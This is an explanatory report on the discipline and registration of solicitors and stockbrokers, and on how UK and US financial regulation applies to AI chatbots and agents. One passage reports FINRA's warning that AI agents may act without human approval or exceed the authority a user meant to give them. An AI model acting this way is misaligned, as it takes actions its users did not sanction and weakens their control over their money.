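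In 2023/24 the Tribunal concluded 78 of the SRA's cases, and 42 ended in striking off. That is about one striking off for every 280 reports the SRA received that year, although many of the cases must have begun with earlier reports. In 2025 the Tribunal struck off 41 people, roughly one in 4,400 of those the profession's regulator covers. Australia's Tax Practitioners Board terminated about one registration in 950, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because striking off has no fixed end while a terminated tax agent can eventually reapply, and because the Australian figure includes companies.

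The SRA received 8,955 misconduct reports in the six months to April 2026, 58 per cent more than in the same months two years earlier, according to The Global Legal Post's *SRA investigations rise as misconduct reports jump by more than half*. It sent 1,322 of them for investigation, about the same proportion as before, so its investigators have far more work. The SRA has proposed higher fees for solicitors to help pay for the extra work.

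### Why dishonesty usually ends a career

*Bolton v Law Society* (1994) is the leading English case on what these penalties are for. The Tribunal had suspended a solicitor for two years for misusing mortgage money, although it did not find him dishonest. A court replaced the suspension with a fine, but the Court of Appeal held that the lower court should not have interfered.

The senior judge, Sir Thomas Bingham, explained that such an order is meant to prevent the solicitor from offending again and, more fundamentally, to maintain a profession whose members the public can trust "to the ends of the earth". Punishment is often not its main purpose. A solicitor's remorse or family troubles count for less than they would in a criminal court, because they do little to restore that trust. In a passage that the law firm Kingsley Napley quotes, Bingham observed that the Tribunal had "almost invariably"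 struck off solicitors for proven dishonesty, however strong the mitigation.

The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal still takes this view and departs from it only in exceptional circumstances. In 2025, 44 people either admitted dishonesty or had it proved against them. The Tribunal struck off 41 people that year, though they may not all have been among the 44. The dishonesty cases included false material in a CV and a false application for a trainee barrister's post, neither of which necessarily harmed a client.

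Akerlof's argument about bad cars supports this severity, since each solicitor who turns out to be a thief makes the title less valuable to honest solicitors. But a profession's reputation depends on what the public finds out. A tribunal that cares most about reputation may severely punish a lie in a CV, while careless advice that no client notices does not harm the profession's image. Rhode had a similar worry about the character test, and thought it also helped lawyers defend their near monopoly.

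### When the regulator closes a firm

Disciplinary proceedings are too slow to help a client whose house deposit is disappearing from a solicitor's account. The SRA can therefore "intervene" by taking control of a practice's money and files, which in effect closes it. The grounds in the *Solicitors Act 1974* include suspected dishonesty, breaches of the accounts rules and the need to protect clients. The SRA does not have to prove misconduct to the Tribunal first. A solicitor who objects generally has only eight days to apply to the High Court.

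After an intervention, the SRA holds the firm's client money on trust and collects the files so that clients can get them back or pass them to another solicitor. *Solicitors Regulation Authority Limited Financial Statements* (2026) records 42 interventions in 2024/25 and 86,674 boxes of paper, containing about 1.2 million files. Legal Futures' *Big rise in complaints about SRA’s handling of intervention files* reports that complaints about the SRA's failure to retrieve clients' documents rose by more than half in a year.

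Whether clients recover their money depends on what happened to it. If it is still in the firm's account, the SRA can return it from the trust. If they lost it through a solicitor's negligence, they can claim on the firm's compulsory insurance. The minimum cover has long been £2 million or £3 million per claim, depending on the firm's legal form, and normally continues for six years after a firm closes. Insurers must cover innocent partners when a colleague steals. As with tax agents' policies, they need not cover the thief, so a theft by a firm's only owner may be uninsured. Most American states do not require lawyers to have insurance.

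The SRA Compensation Fund exists mainly for thefts that insurance does not cover. The SRA (2026) describes it as a fund of last resort for members of the public and small businesses. It can pay people who lose money because a solicitor was dishonest or failed to account for what they were holding, but nobody has a right to a payment. The fund paid out £46.4 million in the year to October 2025, up from £27.9 million the year before.

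Honest solicitors pay for most of the SRA's compensation fund. Annual contributions rose from £30 per solicitor and £660 per firm in 2023–24 to £90 and £2,220 a year later, after several large firms collapsed, including Axiom Ince, where more than £60 million of client money was missing. They have since fallen to £70 and £1,950. Having to contribute gives solicitors a reason to want dishonest firms caught early, although the SRA accepts that clients ultimately bear the cost through higher fees.

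PM Law, a Sheffield-based group with about 25 offices, shut suddenly in February 2026. The SRA (2026) suspects a sophisticated fraud involving about £39.5 million of client money. By 17 April it had paid £9.31 million from its compensation fund on 92 claims and returned another £6.8 million still held by the firm. It had also written to about 25,000 people who seemed to have work in progress with the firm. Legal Futures' *Revealed* (2026) reports that the fund expects to pay £30 million in all.

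The SRA had several chances to notice the problem in the three years before the collapse, when it carried out two forensic investigations of firms in the group and an anti-money-laundering inspection. An independent review found that the SRA never put together what it knew, according to Legal Futures' *SRA review lays bare missed opportunities to act earlier on PM Law* (2026). A review of an earlier collapse, at a firm called SSB, had reached much the same conclusion.

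The first person to face action after the group closed was not a solicitor. The SRA told Parliament that he had fabricated account balances, and that it could act against him more quickly because he was not a solicitor. Solicitors are entitled to a tribunal hearing before they are barred from the profession, so they can take the longest to remove even though they owe clients the strongest duties.

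## How do brokers' registers work, and do they protect clients?

Before hiring an American stockbroker, a client can look up his past employers, his convictions and the complaints other clients have made about him. Few solicitors or tax agents have this much of their history made public. These records also make brokers unusually easy to study, because economists can download them for more than a million people and follow each person from job to job.

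### Joining through a firm

If the café owner lived in the United States and had savings to invest, her broker would be on a register run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that brokerage firms must join and pay for, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. The register listed about 644,000 people at some 4,200 firms when Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) downloaded it for *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*. Brokers mainly carry out trades, often for commission. Roughly half of the people listed were also investment advisers, who mainly give advice and have a stricter duty to put clients first.

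A broker first has to pass exams. The Series 7 covers securities in general, and most states also require the Series 63, on state law. Someone who sells only mutual funds and variable annuities (retirement products whose payout depends on investments) can take the narrower Series 6, while supervisors need the Series 24. These exams test knowledge, and passing more of them doesn't show that a broker is honest. Egan and colleagues found that people who had passed the exams for investment advisers were about 50 per cent more likely than average to face discipline for misconduct, probably because they deal with ordinary households.

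A broker can register only through a firm that takes him on and files Form U4, which lists his work history, any convictions, regulatory actions and customer complaints, and events such as bankruptcy. When he leaves, the firm has 30 days to file Form U5 and give the reason. Regulators report their own disciplinary actions on Form U6. Information from all three forms goes into a database called the Central Registration Depository (CRD). According to FINRA's *Expungement of Customer Dispute Information*, regulators use the database for registration, inspections and discipline, and firms use it when they hire.

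Form U5 is in principle a better source than the forms Australian tax agents fill in about themselves, because it comes from a firm that has seen the broker at work. But the firm may write too little if it fears a lawsuit, or too much if it wants to keep the broker's clients.

Because brokers register through a firm, FINRA can also hold the firm responsible. In *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors*, Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025) explain that FINRA mainly regulates firms, and disciplines those that fail to supervise a broker who commits serious misconduct. It typically examines more than half of its firms each year, so it does not have to wait for clients to notice bad work. Clients can also take a dispute to FINRA's arbitrators, which costs far less than going to court, and the result usually goes on the broker's record.

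Shaw (2026), in *SEC warns new outside activity rule isn't a free-for-all*, reports that a new rule relieves firms of monitoring brokers' side jobs such as bartending or driving for Uber, but firms must still monitor other outside business.

### When the law shuts a broker out

The Securities Exchange Act lists events that automatically disqualify a person, which lawyers call statutory disqualification. The passage quoted in BrokeAndBroker's *FINRA's By-Laws, Article III* includes people whom an American or foreign regulator or exchange has expelled, suspended or barred. CertFuel's *Ineligibility for Membership or Association*, a guide for exam candidates, also lists any felony conviction in the past ten years, some lesser convictions and certain court injunctions. A pending indictment does not disqualify someone.

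A disqualifying event excludes an American broker by default, whereas Australia's Tax Practitioners Board weighs such events case by case. An American firm that wants the broker has to argue for an exception. Once the firm learns of the event, it has ten days to amend his Form U4. It can then end the relationship by filing a Form U5 or apply to keep him, in which case FINRA looks especially closely at how the firm plans to supervise him.

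A fixed list of disqualifying events is quick to apply and predictable, but it only covers people whom a court or regulator has already acted against. About half of the misconduct on brokers' records consists of disputes resolved in the customer's favour, and settling with a customer does not disqualify a broker. For brokers with a history of such disputes, FINRA relies on other tools, including requiring firms to supervise them more closely.

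Clients can see much of the database through BrokerCheck, a free website. It covers a broker's jobs, exams and 23 kinds of "disclosure", from criminal convictions to personal bankruptcy. Many disclosures are only allegations. *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) points out that a written complaint can appear before anyone independent has checked it, even if the customer has named the wrong broker.

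### Britain puts names to responsibilities

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises firms but itself vets only their most senior people. It applies three criteria. The first is honesty, integrity and reputation, which largely overlaps with the character tests for solicitors and tax agents. The second is competence and capability for the particular job. The third is financial soundness, which matters because someone who cannot pay their debts may be tempted to take clients' money. All three call for judgement, so an old conviction does not necessarily disqualify someone.

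Firms apply the same criteria to other staff who could do serious harm, such as investment advisers. Under the regime as introduced, firms must certify each year that these people are still fit for their jobs. A new employer must also ask for references covering the previous six years. These references serve some of the same purposes as Form U5, but they stay private. The FCA's public register does not list customers' complaints about individuals.

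Britain introduced its senior managers regime for banks in 2016 and extended it to most other financial firms in 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas he is responsible for. If the firm breaks the rules in one of those areas and the FCA can show that he did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach, it can penalise him personally, which puts his own money and career at risk. American firms must also give every broker a supervisor, but FINRA often penalises the firm for poor supervision, and the firm's owners pay the penalty.

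This makes it harder for executives to blame a committee. It also makes the FCA's case hard to prove, because the FCA must establish what one person should have done about a failure that many people contributed to.

### What brokers' records reveal

The best-known evidence about the American register comes from the published version of the same study, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), which uses the BrokerCheck records of everyone registered between 2005 and 2015, about 1.2 million people. Egan and colleagues counted six of the 23 kinds of disclosure as misconduct, including settled customer disputes, regulators' findings and departures after allegations. About 7 per cent of advisers had at least one such disclosure, and roughly a third of those had more than one. The median payment to a customer was $40,000.

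A third is a far higher share of repeat offenders than chance would produce. In any one year, 0.6 per cent of advisers acquired a new misconduct disclosure. If misconduct were random and an adviser worked for another 11.25 years after a first offence, the chance of a second would be 1 − (1 − 0.006)^11.25, or about 6.5 per cent. The share in the 2016 working paper was 38 per cent. Malpractice claims against doctors are about as common in a given year as misconduct by advisers, but they are spread much more evenly, and more than half of American doctors face one eventually.

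Past misconduct predicts future misconduct rather well. Of advisers with a new disclosure, 11 per cent had another the next year. The annual risk was still about 4 per cent after five years and 1.5 per cent after nine. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend. A gap remained between advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, so it does not simply reflect a few bad firms.

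The Connecticut study of lawyers found that almost nothing in their applications predicted discipline. Brokers' records predict better because they describe how people behaved with real clients and money. This supports Rhode's case for spending less on character inquiries and more on discipline.

The 7 per cent figure is an imperfect measure of misconduct. It leaves out everything that clients failed to notice, which could be a great deal for a credence good. An adviser who quietly steers pensioners into expensive funds may have a spotless record. The figure may also include cases without misconduct, because some firms settle weak claims when fighting them would cost more. The study also has no comparison group of unregistered brokers, so we cannot tell from it whether misconduct would be more common without a register.

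According to the working paper, about half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44 per cent of those found work in the industry within a year. About 28 of every 100 offenders were therefore still out of the industry a year later. Those who found new jobs earned about 10 per cent less.

Advisers with misconduct records tended to join firms that already employed more people with records, and these firms were less likely to dismiss anyone for a new offence. Within the UBS group, about one in seven advisers had a record at UBS Financial Services, which mostly advises households, compared with one in seventy at UBS Securities, which probably deals with institutions. Misconduct was also more common in counties with older and less educated residents. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in customers who do not check advisers' records, while others compete for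 those who do. The pattern fits this explanation but does not prove it, since firms with many retail customers also have more people who might complain.

### Records that brokers can erase

A record can only predict misconduct if it is complete, but brokers can get complaints deleted through a process called expungement. A broker usually asks an arbitrator to find that a complaint is false, clearly mistaken or about something he was not involved in. If a court confirms the decision, FINRA removes the complaint from CRD as well as BrokerCheck, so regulators lose it too. It is fair to give brokers some remedy of this kind, since BrokerCheck publishes unverified allegations.

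Arbitrators used to freely grant brokers' requests to expunge allegations from their records. Honigsberg and Jacob found 6,660 requests between 2007 and 2016, equivalent to about 12 per cent of the allegations that customers and firms made in those years. When arbitrators ruled on the merits, they approved 84 per cent of requests.

Brokers whose complaints were deleted were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. Part of the difference must arise because brokers who seek expungement are far more likely to deal with the public. Still, the deleted complaints were evidently not all baseless and contained information that a client would have wanted. The figure is lower than the fivefold risk among advisers whose records remained, which suggests that arbitrators removed some baseless complaints. However, the two studies cover different years and use different methods.

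Honigsberg and Jacob also asked whether deleting a complaint, known as expungement, makes a broker behave worse. Brokers who won expungement may have had better cases than those who lost, so the researchers used a lottery in how arbitrators were chosen, which economists call an instrumental variable. FINRA's computer drew up a random list of arbitrators for each case, and the two sides struck some names and ranked the rest. Some lists happened to contain more lenient arbitrators than others. A broker's luck in this draw affected his chance of success but was unrelated to his honesty, so any later difference in conduct between lucky and unlucky brokers should be a result of the expungement.

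On this measure, brokers who won expungement later had 0.31 more years with allegations than those who lost. Winning may have made them bolder. It also reduced the penalty they would face for another offence, because FINRA punishes repeat offenders more heavily and does not count expunged complaints.

The result applies only to borderline cases, where the choice of arbitrator decided the outcome. Much of the increase consists of further complaints that the brokers later got deleted, so it is less alarming than it looks. Some of those complaints may have been false, and brokers who had won one deletion may have been quicker to request another.

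In October 2023, FINRA tightened its rules on removing customer complaints from brokers' records. When a broker requests removal separately from the customer's own claim, three specially trained arbitrators now hear the request, and all three must agree to grant it. A computer selects them at random, and the parties cannot strike any of them. The broker generally has two years from the end of the customer's case to apply, or three years from the first report of a complaint that never became a case. State regulators receive notice and can attend the hearing.

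Requests fell sharply at first. Rozen, in *Expungement Requests at Finra Drop Nearly 80% Following Reforms*, reported 143 separate requests between October 2023 and December 2024, compared with 681 in the same period a year earlier, although brokers had inflated the earlier number by rushing to beat the deadline. FINRA's own figures show that such cases then rose from 144 in 2024 to 313 in 2025. The success rate has also risen. Arbitrators agreed to delete 38 of 62 disclosures in 2024, 174 of 254 in 2025, and 46 of 61, or three quarters, in the first two months of 2026.

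Some brokers have sought expungement outside FINRA. In Financial Planning's *Stricter FINRA rules lead to cliff-drop in advisor requests for expungement*, a lawyer who specialises in expungement said he probably filed two or three requests in the courts or with private arbitrators for each one at FINRA. Private arbitrators do not publish their decisions, and the customer who complained may never hear about the case. A court still has to confirm the result, and the broker must give FINRA a chance to object. Rozen could not establish whether FINRA had ever objected.

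### Who reads the record?

Even a complete record does little for clients who never look at it. Honigsberg and Jacob cite an estimate that about 263,000 people visited BrokerCheck in a month in 2018. That is a small audience, given that more than half of American households had sought advice from a financial professional by 2010, and some of the visitors must have been employers, lawyers and journalists. The visitors were older, wealthier and better educated than the average internet user. Some brokers did not know about the site either. Honigsberg and Jacob telephoned 554 of them, and several of the 19 who agreed to talk were surprised to learn that the public could see complaints.

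Evidence from another trade suggests that people pay little attention to official credentials when they have other information. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied a website where Americans hire professionals for home improvements. The data covered more than a million requests from 2015, according to JLC's *Research*, an article in a building trade magazine. The site verified professionals' licences and displayed the result, but when a licence appeared varied for reasons unrelated to the job, so the economists could isolate its effect on customers' choices. The licence had very little effect, while reviews and prices mattered much more.

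This is a convincing test of whether displaying a licence wins customers, but not of whether licensing protects them. Customers may ignore the licence because they assume the state has already screened out incompetent providers. They can also use reviews to judge a new kitchen more reliably than a pension.

The 2020 working paper by Farronato and colleagues also compared occupations and states with stricter and looser licensing laws. Stricter laws were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with better reviews or more customers returning to the site. These are correlations, and states with strict laws may differ in other ways. Reviews and return visits are also weak measures of quality, because customers cannot see some defects, such as faulty wiring inside a wall.

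Research on licensing in general is only slightly more favourable. A 2015 White House review, *Occupational Licensing*, found that stricter rules went with higher prices in nine of 11 studies, but with better quality in only two of 12. Licensing has sometimes worked where the harm is serious and easy to count. For example, Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that laws requiring American midwives to hold licences reduced maternal deaths in the early twentieth century.

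Employers read brokers' records more carefully than clients do. In Honigsberg and Jacob's lottery, brokers who won expungement were 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm than those who lost. The firm would normally have known about the complaint in either case, so it seems to have worried that other people could find out. Public records can therefore protect clients who never look at them, as long as employers believe that other people will check.

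### Moving to a weaker register

FINRA tried to use employers' caution. In 2018 it proposed that firms consult it before hiring brokers with serious records, and that some firms would then need its approval, which is slow and expensive to get. In 2019 it proposed that firms with unusually many such brokers might have to set money aside for customers' claims. Firms began dismissing brokers before either rule took effect in its final form. About 4,000 brokers, or 0.6 per cent of the total, met the definition of high risk.

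Many brokers also hold licences to sell insurance, which come from the states, not FINRA. Honigsberg and colleagues found that after the first proposal, high-risk brokers with an insurance licence became about 2 percentage points more likely to leave FINRA's register each year, compared with colleagues at the same firm and in the same county. High-risk brokers without one were no more likely to leave than before. Before 2018, there was no unusual gap in departure rates between high-risk and other brokers with insurance licences, which makes it more plausible that the proposals caused the change.

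The brokers who left could still do similar work. Over 90 per cent of those in insurance were licensed to sell annuities, and over 75 per cent could sell variable annuities, which carry much the same risks for a client as other investments. Honigsberg and colleagues report that 98 per cent of the high-risk brokers who left after 2018 were still licensed to sell insurance.

The 98 per cent figure is hard to take at face value. Of all the brokers who left FINRA's register between 2012 and 2022, only about 27 per cent were on another financial register at the end of that period. Honigsberg and colleagues say that part of their data covers only people who were still registered somewhere in 2022. If the 98 per cent comes from that group, it shows where brokers went if they stayed in finance, but not how many stayed.

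In the year after serious misconduct, brokers with no other registration were only a few percentage points more likely than their colleagues to leave FINRA's register. For brokers who also had an insurance licence, the difference was almost 36 points. The exact figure is uncertain because the insurance lists leave out anyone who had given up their licence by 2022, but the gap between the two groups is very large. Earlier studies had counted many of these departures as proof that the industry was getting rid of its worst people.

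A ban may achieve little if the broker holds a licence in another field. In 2008 FINRA barred one broker from working for any of its member firms, alleging that he had lost clients' money and sent them false statements to hide it. Two years later the federal commodities regulator fined him $150,000 and barred him from its field too. But he kept the insurance licence he had held since 1978. In 2022 he was still licensed in Florida to sell products including variable annuities, and was selling for at least 20 insurers.

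Someone unfit to manage savings might do no harm selling car insurance, and would still earn a living, but fewer than 15 per cent of the former brokers who moved to insurance were licensed to sell that kind of product. In Texas, the only state with usable public data, insurance agents with past misconduct were more than 12 times as likely to offend again as the average agent was to offend at all. Former brokers with clean records did better than other agents, so the problem lies with past offenders, not with former brokers in general.

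Insurance regulators are poorly placed to deal with brokers who move into insurance after serious misconduct. Insurance agents usually sell for several companies, none of which has much responsibility for supervising them, and they often owe clients a weaker duty than brokers do. State insurance departments have an average of about $155 to spend per licensed agent, and some of that must go towards regulating insurers. Money seems to matter, because brokers with serious misconduct were less likely to move into insurance in states where the regulator had a bigger budget or imposed more fines.

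The registers are also poorly connected. BrokerCheck and the SEC's site for investment advisers identify each person by the same number, so anyone can follow a career across both. State insurance departments use a different number, and no single website lets consumers check an insurance agent's past. When Honigsberg and colleagues asked the states for records of agents' misconduct, most refused, often because the information was confidential or because nobody kept track of it. The researchers had to match names and postcodes across millions of entries to find the brokers who had moved into insurance.

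## Which AI agents do existing regimes already cover?

Each American register covers only certain kinds of work, so a broker who leaves FINRA's register can often go on selling similar products under an insurance licence. These limits also determine whether the provider of an AI agent needs permission. Legislators set most of them before such agents existed, and the result can depend on whether a statute regulates what any "person" does or what an "individual" does.

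### Persons and individuals

Britain's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* forbids any person to carry on a regulated activity without authorisation or an exemption. Because the law treats companies, but not software, as persons, a company whose AI agent arranges investments for customers is itself carrying on the activity, much as if it had hired staff to do it. Acting without authorisation is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, and customers can generally recover what they paid under the resulting agreements.

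In American mortgage law, by contrast, the *SAFE Act* of 2008 defines a loan originator as an individual who takes an application for a home loan and offers or negotiates its terms for pay. To get a state licence, that individual must supply fingerprints, take at least 20 hours of classes and score at least 75 per cent on a written test.

Suppose a lender's AI agent takes the café owner's mortgage application and negotiates the rate with her. On one reading, no individual has originated the loan, so nobody needs the licence and she loses the protection it was meant to give. On another, the lender may do this work only through licensed individuals, so it cannot use the agent, which can't be fingerprinted or take the classes. The lender can avoid the problem by having a licensed employee make every offer, but it then loses much of the saving. The agent's competence at mortgages makes no difference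 on either reading.

### The British perimeter and the general-purpose chatbot

The most thorough official study of these boundaries is the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, published in July 2026. The FCA's board had asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, how AI might change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. In the opening paper, *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), Mills asked whether AI could provide the equivalent of advice or broking from outside the perimeter. His team surveyed more than 5,000 consumers, ran focus groups and compared other countries' approaches.

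Mills concluded that the perimeter was broadly sound because it covers specified activities whatever technology a firm uses. According to the law firm Freshfields in *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), he worried most that general-purpose AI may steer people's financial decisions without clearly carrying on any of those activities. A chatbot might suggest a savings account to someone who has described her income and debts, and its provider might earn a referral fee if she opens it. Regulated firms complained to Mills that they could not offer such personal help without meeting obligations that the chatbot's provider escapes.

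Mills wanted the FCA to start a review, within three to six months, of how people use general-purpose models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. If the FCA keeps to that timetable, the review will begin by early January 2027. The law firm CMS's *The Mills Review* gives Claude and Gemini as examples of such models. Mills did not recommend expanding the perimeter immediately.

EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA currently treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. The distinction is odd for a regime based on activities. The FCA's perimeter guidance has long listed interactive software among the ways a firm can give advice. If a specialist app and a general chatbot both tell the café owner to sell one fund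 and buy another, they have done the same thing for her, whatever their makers intended.

The solicitor Gareth Fatchett (2026) attacks the FCA's position on these grounds in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*. He describes asking several widely available models for specific financial advice, and argues that the FCA's conclusion deserves serious scrutiny. He concedes that there are "genuine legal complications". One may be that the provider of a general chatbot has not set out to advise on investments and does not know which conversations will turn to pensions. If it needed authorisation for all of them, it might make the chatbot refuse such questions, and people who cannot afford an adviser would lose a free source of help. That is a reason for Parliament to write a lighter rule for chatbots, but it does not show that their answers are not advice.

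Many consumers misunderstand what protection they have when they use AI for financial help. EconoTimes reports an FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. About 80 per cent of the less experienced investors had used AI for help, and 44 per cent of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. In a separate FCA survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40 per cent knew that someone who takes advice on investment options from a general-purpose tool would have no formal route to redress.

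So far the FCA has responded by asking for better warnings. In October 2026 Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, called on AI providers to publish "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", but set no deadline. Disclaimers may correct the 44 per cent who are mistaken, if they read the warnings. The American homeowners paid little attention to a contractor's licence, which gives little reason to expect that users will read a disclaimer, and those who do still have nowhere to complain.

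Three days after Rusu's speech, Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reported that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, had ruled out pressing for new legislation. The FCA can clarify the boundary of regulation, but only Parliament or ministers can change it, so chatbots may stay outside it for some time.

### When a product grows into regulation

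AI agents are harder to keep outside the regulatory perimeter than chatbots because they act. Mills described a spectrum of five human roles, from the "Operator", who uses AI as a tool on demand, to the "Observer", who watches while AI acts continuously within preset limits. Most financial firms' systems are still near the Operator end. One in five adults in his research was open to letting AI make decisions for them.

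The four regulators in the DRCF addressed personal AI agents together on 30 October 2026. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains how existing law applies to these agents and what each regulator is already doing about them. A single purchase can concern all four regulators. If Muse buys the café owner a coffee machine, the competition authority may be interested in whether Meta favoured a shop that pays it, the data regulator in what Meta learned about her, and the FCA in how she paid.

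On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a joint letter to the Chancellor and other ministers, setting out what the regulators expect of companies bringing personal agents to market. They want providers to talk to them "early and openly", and complained that not all had done so. The letter is mild, but it suggests that regulators heard about some products rather late. Prior authorisation is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the provider accepts that it needs to apply.

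In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) welcomed the letter but criticised the government for having no published position on agents that use public services for citizens. If the café owner were British and asked her agent to claim a benefit or deal with HMRC, financial regulation would barely apply, and nobody senior has explained what the agent may do on a government website or who puts things right if it makes a mistake.

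On 24 November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. In a passage highlighted by Stan (2026) in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, the FCA warns that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. Once an agent starts transactions, moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, its provider has to work out which of those activities need authorisation.

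Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists five activities on the page that may need it:

- payment services
- financial promotions, which are invitations to buy financial products
- authorised information services, presumably those that collect data from a customer's accounts
- credit broking or intermediation
- financial advice

A shopping agent could end up doing several of these even if its provider never decided to enter finance. Finding a television and filling in a delivery address is ordinary shopping. If the agent then introduces the user to a lender so that she can pay in instalments, its provider may be broking credit. If it reads her bank balance to check whether she can afford the television, it may be providing an information service too.

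Some products will need authorisation from launch, and others will need it later, as their providers add functions. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an application that at first only presents financial information. A human tax agent who starts selling pensions knows that he has entered a new line of work, but a software update can give an AI agent new abilities for every user at once. A general-purpose agent may even combine existing tools in a way that its provider did not plan. The FCA intends to keep assessing these products as they change, and can intervene against companies that offer regulated services without permission.

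It is uncertain how this will work against a large foreign platform. The FCA has threatened to use its powers, but it also offers developers advice before they apply, testing through its AI Lab, and an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and policymakers. It has good reason to prefer talking to developers early, since the alternative is to prosecute them or block a product that millions of people may already use.

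### What the authorised firm must still do

When a bank buys its AI from another company, the bank and its senior managers remain responsible. Albu reports that the FCA expects firms to understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks those systems create, and which controls would work in ordinary conditions and under stress. The Consumer Duty also applies, so firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial goals.

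These duties resemble a solicitor's responsibility for her paralegal, and under them the regulator doesn't have to decide whether software can owe a duty itself. Their weakness is that a bank may have little control over a model it rents. Mills warned that opaque decisions and changes in a model's behaviour could make it harder to identify the responsible manager, or harder for that manager to show meaningful control. Firms asked him what "reasonable steps" would mean in practice, and a committee of MPs had already called for guidance by the end of 2026. In October the FCA published examples of good practice, but EconoTimes notes that they add no new requirements.

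Firms must also prepare for their customers' agents. Suppose Muse asks the café owner's bank to move £5,000. The FCA expects the bank to have worked out how it will recognise an agent, what the owner has consented to, what the agent may do, and how she can get help if something goes wrong. The bank should also consider whether to accept payment orders from agents at all.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it is unclear whether the consumer, the AI developer, the payment provider or the merchant is liable when an agent's payment goes wrong. British payment rules generally make the payment provider bear the loss from a transaction the customer did not authorise. But if a café owner gives an agent a budget of £100 a month and it spends £90 on the wrong coffee beans, she has neither specifically authorised the purchase nor forbidden it. It is not obvious under the rules who should bear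 that loss.

Mills expected that firms would ask a human to confirm each step if they couldn't settle who pays for an outside agent's mistakes. This would protect customers' money but remove much of the reason for having an agent. Business Quarter reports that the FCA's guidance for consumers describes both approving each transaction and setting limits in advance.

As a remedy, Mills proposed a framework of common standards for how firms should authorise and identify agents and hold someone to account for them. It would build on existing rules rather than create a new regime. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that Britain does not define an agent's identity, and that Mills wanted consumers to be able to grant limited authority that they can revoke and others can verify. Rusu said in October that the FCA was incorporating six of his seven recommendations into its current work. She also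 promised work on such a framework with industry, other regulators and AI laboratories, but again gave no date.

### Automated advisers in America

The United States has regulated automated investment advice for years. The *Investment Advisers Act of 1940* applies to any person or company in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. Betterment and Wealthfront, which use algorithms to choose and manage portfolios, are therefore registered investment advisers and owe clients the same duty of loyalty as a human adviser. The SEC's 2017 guidance for these "robo-advisers" focused on whether they explain how their algorithms work, ask clients enough questions to give suitable advice, and test their own systems.

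The SEC has enforced these duties. In 2018 it fined Wealthfront $250,000 over a service that sold investments at a loss to reduce clients' tax bills. American tax law disallows such a loss if the investor buys the same investment back within 30 days. Wealthfront had told clients it would monitor their accounts for these repurchases. It did not, which very few clients could have noticed, and repurchases occurred in at least 31 per cent of the accounts using the service.

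A larger case concerned divided loyalty. In 2022 three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Their robo-adviser charged no advisory fee but kept part of each portfolio in cash, which a Schwab bank lent out at a profit. According to the SEC, Schwab did not tell clients that its own analysis showed they would earn less as a result in most market conditions. The algorithm worked as Schwab had designed it, so a regulator would have needed to examine how the company made its money, not just the software's competence, to have a good chance of finding the problem.

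Both cases involved companies that had registered. It is less clear whether the provider of a general-purpose chatbot has to register. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter did not have to register, because he gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. A chatbot that discusses a user's own savings does not fit this exception well. Its provider could argue that subscribers pay for a general assistant and that the provider is not in the business of investment advice. The FCA's reasoning in Britain is similar.

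An agent that places trades may also make its provider a broker. American law defines a broker as a person in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others, and courts and the SEC treat a fee on each trade as a strong sign that someone is a broker. Meta hopes to earn fees on what Muse buys. If an agent bought shares under the same arrangement, its provider would have difficulty arguing that it was not a broker.

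FINRA's authority extends only to its member firms. In a June 2024 notice, it reminded them that its rules are technologically neutral and apply whether a firm builds an AI tool or buys one. In its 2026 oversight report, it warned that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or reason through so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor agents and where to keep a human involved. But FINRA cannot inspect a technology company outside its membership whose agent uses a customer's password to log into her brokerage account.

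An agent can manage large bank deposits without coming under any of these registers. For example, it could check interest rates every night and move the café owner's savings to whichever bank pays most. The Advisers Act and the definition of a broker both apply only where securities are involved, and in *Marine Bank v. Weaver* (1982) the Supreme Court held that an ordinary bank certificate of deposit is not a security. If the agent only gives instructions and never holds the money, its provider may not need a money transmitter licence either, although state laws vary.

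Banking law recognises businesses that place other people's deposits, but it mainly limits which banks may accept those deposits and does not require the businesses to put depositors first. The provider of an AI agent that places deposits could take commissions from banks and send savings to the one that pays it best. A registered investment adviser would have to disclose that conflict. A wider danger is that many depositors using similar agents could all leave a weak bank on the same night.

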